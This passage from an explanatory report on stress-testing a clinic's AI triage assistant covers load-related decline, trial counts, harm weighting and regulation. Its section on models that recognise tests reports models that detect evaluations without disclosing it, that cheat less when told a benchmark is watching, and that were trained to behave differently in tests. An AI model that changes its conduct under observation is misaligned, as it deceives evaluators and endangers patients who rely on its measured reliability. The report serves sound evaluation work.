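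To test whether the decline is gradual or abrupt, the clinic can compare a smooth curve, such as the logistic, with a change-point model. The simplest change-point model has one success rate up to a load c and another above it:

P(x) = a when x ≤ c, and P(x) = b when x > c

The clinic fits both models to the results for three-quarters of the patients and uses the models to predict the results for the rest. A flexible model can fit its training data too closely, but that doesn't help it predict results for new patients. The score for each held-out trial is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome.

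Suppose that with 48 documents the smooth curve predicts 90% success and the change-point model 96%, and the assistant catches 96 of 100 held-out emergencies. The scores are

smooth: 96 ln 0.90 + 4 ln 0.10 = −19.3

change-point: 96 ln 0.96 + 4 ln 0.04 = −16.8

The change-point model scores 2.5 higher than the smooth curve, which means it makes this result about 12 times as probable. The clinic adds up these differences over all the loads. The smooth curve should have both a floor and a ceiling, because without them it might lose for that reason alone.

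A steep smooth curve and a true jump look the same if performance falls entirely between two tested loads. For the clinic, the range of loads over which performance falls matters more than whether the decline is a curve or a jump. The clinic should also plot each emergency separately, because averaging can hide sudden breakdowns.

### How many trials are enough

For n independent trials with success rate p, the usual 95% margin of error is

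1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 trials and a rate of 50%, this is 6.9 points either way. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,400 trials.

The formula gives zero when the assistant has never failed, which is too optimistic. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. A perfect record over 300 emergencies is therefore compatible with missing one in a hundred. Ruling out a miss rate of one in a thousand at the same 5% level takes about 3,000 trials without a miss.

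These calculations assume independent trials, and repeated runs of the same case are not independent. If the clinic runs 30 emergencies ten times each and the assistant catches all of them, the clinic has 300 successes but only 30 different emergencies. The assistant could still fail on up to about 10% of the emergencies that patients bring, if none of that kind was among the 30. Repeats measure how consistently the assistant handles a case, but new cases are needed to learn how widely the result holds. The 16 versions of each ChatGPT Health case were not independent either.

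A limit on load should be based on the upper end of the plausible range for the miss rate. Suppose the clinic will accept a miss rate of 1%. An assistant that misses none of 300 independent emergencies with 32 documents just meets that standard. If it misses three of 300 with 48 documents, it fails, because the true rate could be as high as 2.6% even though the observed rate is 1%.

The same caution applies to the combinations with the highest miss rates. If the true miss rate were 5% in all 32 combinations, with 100 trials in each, there would be a 60% chance that at least one showed a rate of 10% or more. The clinic should retest the worst few with new patients before concluding that the combination is the cause. If the rate stays high, then however good the average is, that combination needs its own safeguard.

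Counting all errors equally can also hide a dangerous change. Suppose the clinic gives a missed emergency a weight of 100, a delayed urgent case 10 and a needless visit 1.

| Errors per 1,000 messages | Light load | Heavy load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed emergencies | 2 | 6 |
| Delayed urgent cases | 10 | 10 |
| Needless visits | 60 | 20 |
| All errors | 72 | 36 |
| Weighted harm | 360 | 720 |

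Under heavy load, the assistant makes half as many errors but does twice as much harm. The weight given to each type of error is a judgement, so the clinic should set the weights before it sees the results and publish the raw counts too. A separate limit on missed emergencies would prevent a drop in needless visits from offsetting deaths in the total.

### When a stable average hides changed answers

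Suppose an assistant is tested on 100 patients' cases. Under load, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50% on ten of them, rises from 50% to 100% on ten others, and stays the same on the rest. Its average accuracy doesn't change, but it has become less reliable for ten patients.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found this pattern with meaningless text. They put about 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words (random strings of letters) in front of questions from four tests. For each question, they collected 20 answers without the pseudo-words and 20 with them, two for each of ten pseudo-word texts. The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro, with changes in percentage points. The third column averages the size of the change on each question, whether up or down.

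| Model | Change in average accuracy | Average size of change per question | Average loss on the worst tenth of questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Some of this change would occur by chance, even without pseudo-words. A model that is right half the time on a question might get 12 of 20 right in one batch and 8 in the next, and questions with such bad luck are more likely to land in the worst tenth. The researchers estimated the chance change by resampling the answers they had collected without pseudo-words, then subtracted it. The last two columns show the remaining change.

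The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model were, on average, uncorrelated with those in another, so a list of fragile cases from one assistant is little use for testing the next. A more accurate model is also not necessarily steadier. Instruction-tuned Gemma 4 12B scored 78.5% on the older MMLU test, up from 58.5% for the untuned version, but its loss on the worst tenth grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points. The clinic should repeat its test after every model update.

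Even ten tokens of pseudo-words caused some instability, and more text generally made it worse. GPT-5.5's loss on its worst questions stopped growing after 100 tokens, while GPT-5.4's kept growing up to 10,000. Which questions changed also depended on the length. For GPT-5.4, the changes at ten tokens were almost uncorrelated with those at 10,000, so a case that passes a short test may still fail a long one.

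These models ran with little or no reasoning. Allowing GPT-5.4 a low level of reasoning greatly reduced both kinds of instability, but raising it from medium to high did not reduce the loss on the worst questions. The clinic would therefore test each emergency many times at the most important loads, using the reasoning setting it plans to deploy, and report the worst cases separately.

### Failures that the test creates

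A test can create failures by limiting how many tokens a model can use, as CogniLoad and some of Apple's puzzles did. The clinic should record why each reply ended, count unfinished replies separately from wrong ones, and rerun the unfinished cases with a higher limit. Advice that breaks off halfway is still a problem for the patient, but the clinic can fix it by raising the limit rather than finding a better model.

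The answer format needs the same check, since the format can change measured under-triage considerably. The main test should ask for a category if the clinic's software will show staff one, and for free text if that is what patients will read. For free text, physicians should judge what a patient would do after reading the answer.

Grading errors can distort the measured decline if they become more common as load rises, perhaps because replies get longer. If a grading model wrongly fails 1% of good replies at light load and 8% at heavy load, those errors alone create an apparent decline of up to 7 percentage points. Physicians who don't know the load should therefore check some replies from every level, including some that the grader passed. A faulty prompt can also distort the results, for instance if the software silently cuts off the oldest part of a long file and removes the document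 that matters.

### Warning signs and what staff can do

A breakdown is less dangerous if the assistant first fails at something easier to check. In people, a second task often suffers before the main one. The clinic could ask the assistant to also list the dates of the last three prescriptions, which software can check instantly, and plot accuracy on both tasks against the number of documents. If the assistant starts getting dates wrong at 32 documents and missing emergencies at 56, the date errors give useful warning. If both problems start at 56, the date errors give no warning, and the extra work may even make the assistant worse at finding emergencies.

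Gupta and colleagues' Extraneous Load Score would add no work, but it is unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of load and requires access to the model's internals, which most clinics don't have. For loads the clinic has tested, a count of documents and tokens may be a better trigger.

The assistant can also abstain, or decline to answer. Abstaining helps only in cases the assistant would otherwise get wrong, so the clinic should report how often the assistant abstains and its miss rate on the cases it answers. The results for ChatGPT Health suggest that stated confidence is a poor trigger for abstaining, and an instruction to always give an answer leaves the assistant no way to abstain.

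Disagreement between repeated answers is a somewhat better sign. In the pseudo-word experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that answers tended to change more on questions where a model was already inconsistent, although the correlation was modest (0.21) and did not predict whether the change would help or hurt. Suppose the clinic asks for each rating three times and calls a nurse whenever the three disagree. If the assistant misses a particular emergency half the time, the check catches it 75% of the time. If the assistant misses it 98% of the time, all three answers usually agree, and the check catches it only 6% of the time. The check would therefore miss most consistent errors, like those in the two asthma cases.

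Shortening the context addresses a likely cause of the breakdown. The clinic could pass on only the documents that a search finds relevant, but the search can leave out the one that matters. Suppose shorter files lower the miss rate from 8% to 3%, but the search leaves out the crucial document in 4% of emergencies and the assistant then misses them all. The total miss rate is 6.9%, so most of the benefit is lost. The clinic therefore has to test the search and the assistant together.

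A person should take over when a message exceeds the tested limit. If the limit is 32 documents and 7% of 600 nightly messages exceed it, a nurse has to read 42 extra files, the longest of the night. If staff cannot keep up, the handover rule will delay care for the patients it is meant to protect. The nurse should also read the message before seeing the assistant's rating, because a confident wrong answer can mislead people too.

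### Models that recognise a test

All these measurements assume that the assistant behaves the same way in testing as in use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. A tester who reads only what the model writes would therefore miss nearly all the cases in which it recognizes a test.

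AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening in its tests of unreleased models. In the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

As *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out, a model that recognises a test may behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the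 purpose of the evaluation changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

A small experiment on a newer model seems to conflict with this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The line may have hinted at the purpose of the test as well as its existence, because it mentions behaviour. That would be consistent with the OpenAI result.

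Other evidence suggests that recognizing a test often changes a model's behavior little. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that a safety claim should specify which form of awareness the testers measured. The effect evidently depends on the model and the test, so the clinic has to measure it for its own assistant.

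The clinic can start by making the test look like ordinary work. Real messages, with identifying details removed, are better than textbook cases, and the added documents should come from real files. The clinic can also run some cases with and without a line that reveals the test's purpose. If that line changes the miss rate, the assistant is sensitive to the test's purpose, and the measured curve may not hold in use.

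A stronger check is a shadow trial, in which the assistant rates copies of live messages while clinicians make all the decisions. The clinic should add irrelevant documents to a random selection of the copies. Sicker patients have longer files, so comparing miss rates at natural loads would not separate the effect of load from that of illness. If the resulting curve matches the one from the earlier test, that test is probably a fair guide to how the assistant will perform in use. The trial may take months because emergencies are rare.

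Testers with access to a model's internals can also try adjusting its activations so that it behaves in a test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. If the clinic finds a large gap it cannot explain, it should likewise refuse to certify the assistant.

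### What developers and regulators ask for

Developers publish a lot of testing, most of it organised around risks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of evaluations, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Developers could vary load in small steps in any of these, but none inherently produces a degradation curve.

Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that the report gives little information about the direction or size of the effect. Without those, a buyer such as the clinic can't tell whether the published results make the model look better or worse than it is.

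The EU AI Act treats systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those from interaction with people. Article 9 requires testing before a system goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds the provider set in advance. Neither article specifies how many load levels to test or requires any particular test of combined pressures.

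Medical-device guidance is similarly general. The good machine learning practice principles that US, Canadian and British regulators published in 2021 call for statistically sound tests under clinically relevant conditions, with attention to important subgroups and confounding factors. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to report performance in relevant subgroups, along with the uncertainty of the estimates. A long patient file is a clinically relevant condition, but neither document calls for measuring how performance changes as the file grows.

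None of these rules explicitly requires a degradation curve. Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest, because it requires providers to describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect a system's accuracy. A provider that had measured the clinic's curve would have to disclose the fall between 48 and 64 documents, but one that had tested only short files might not know about it.
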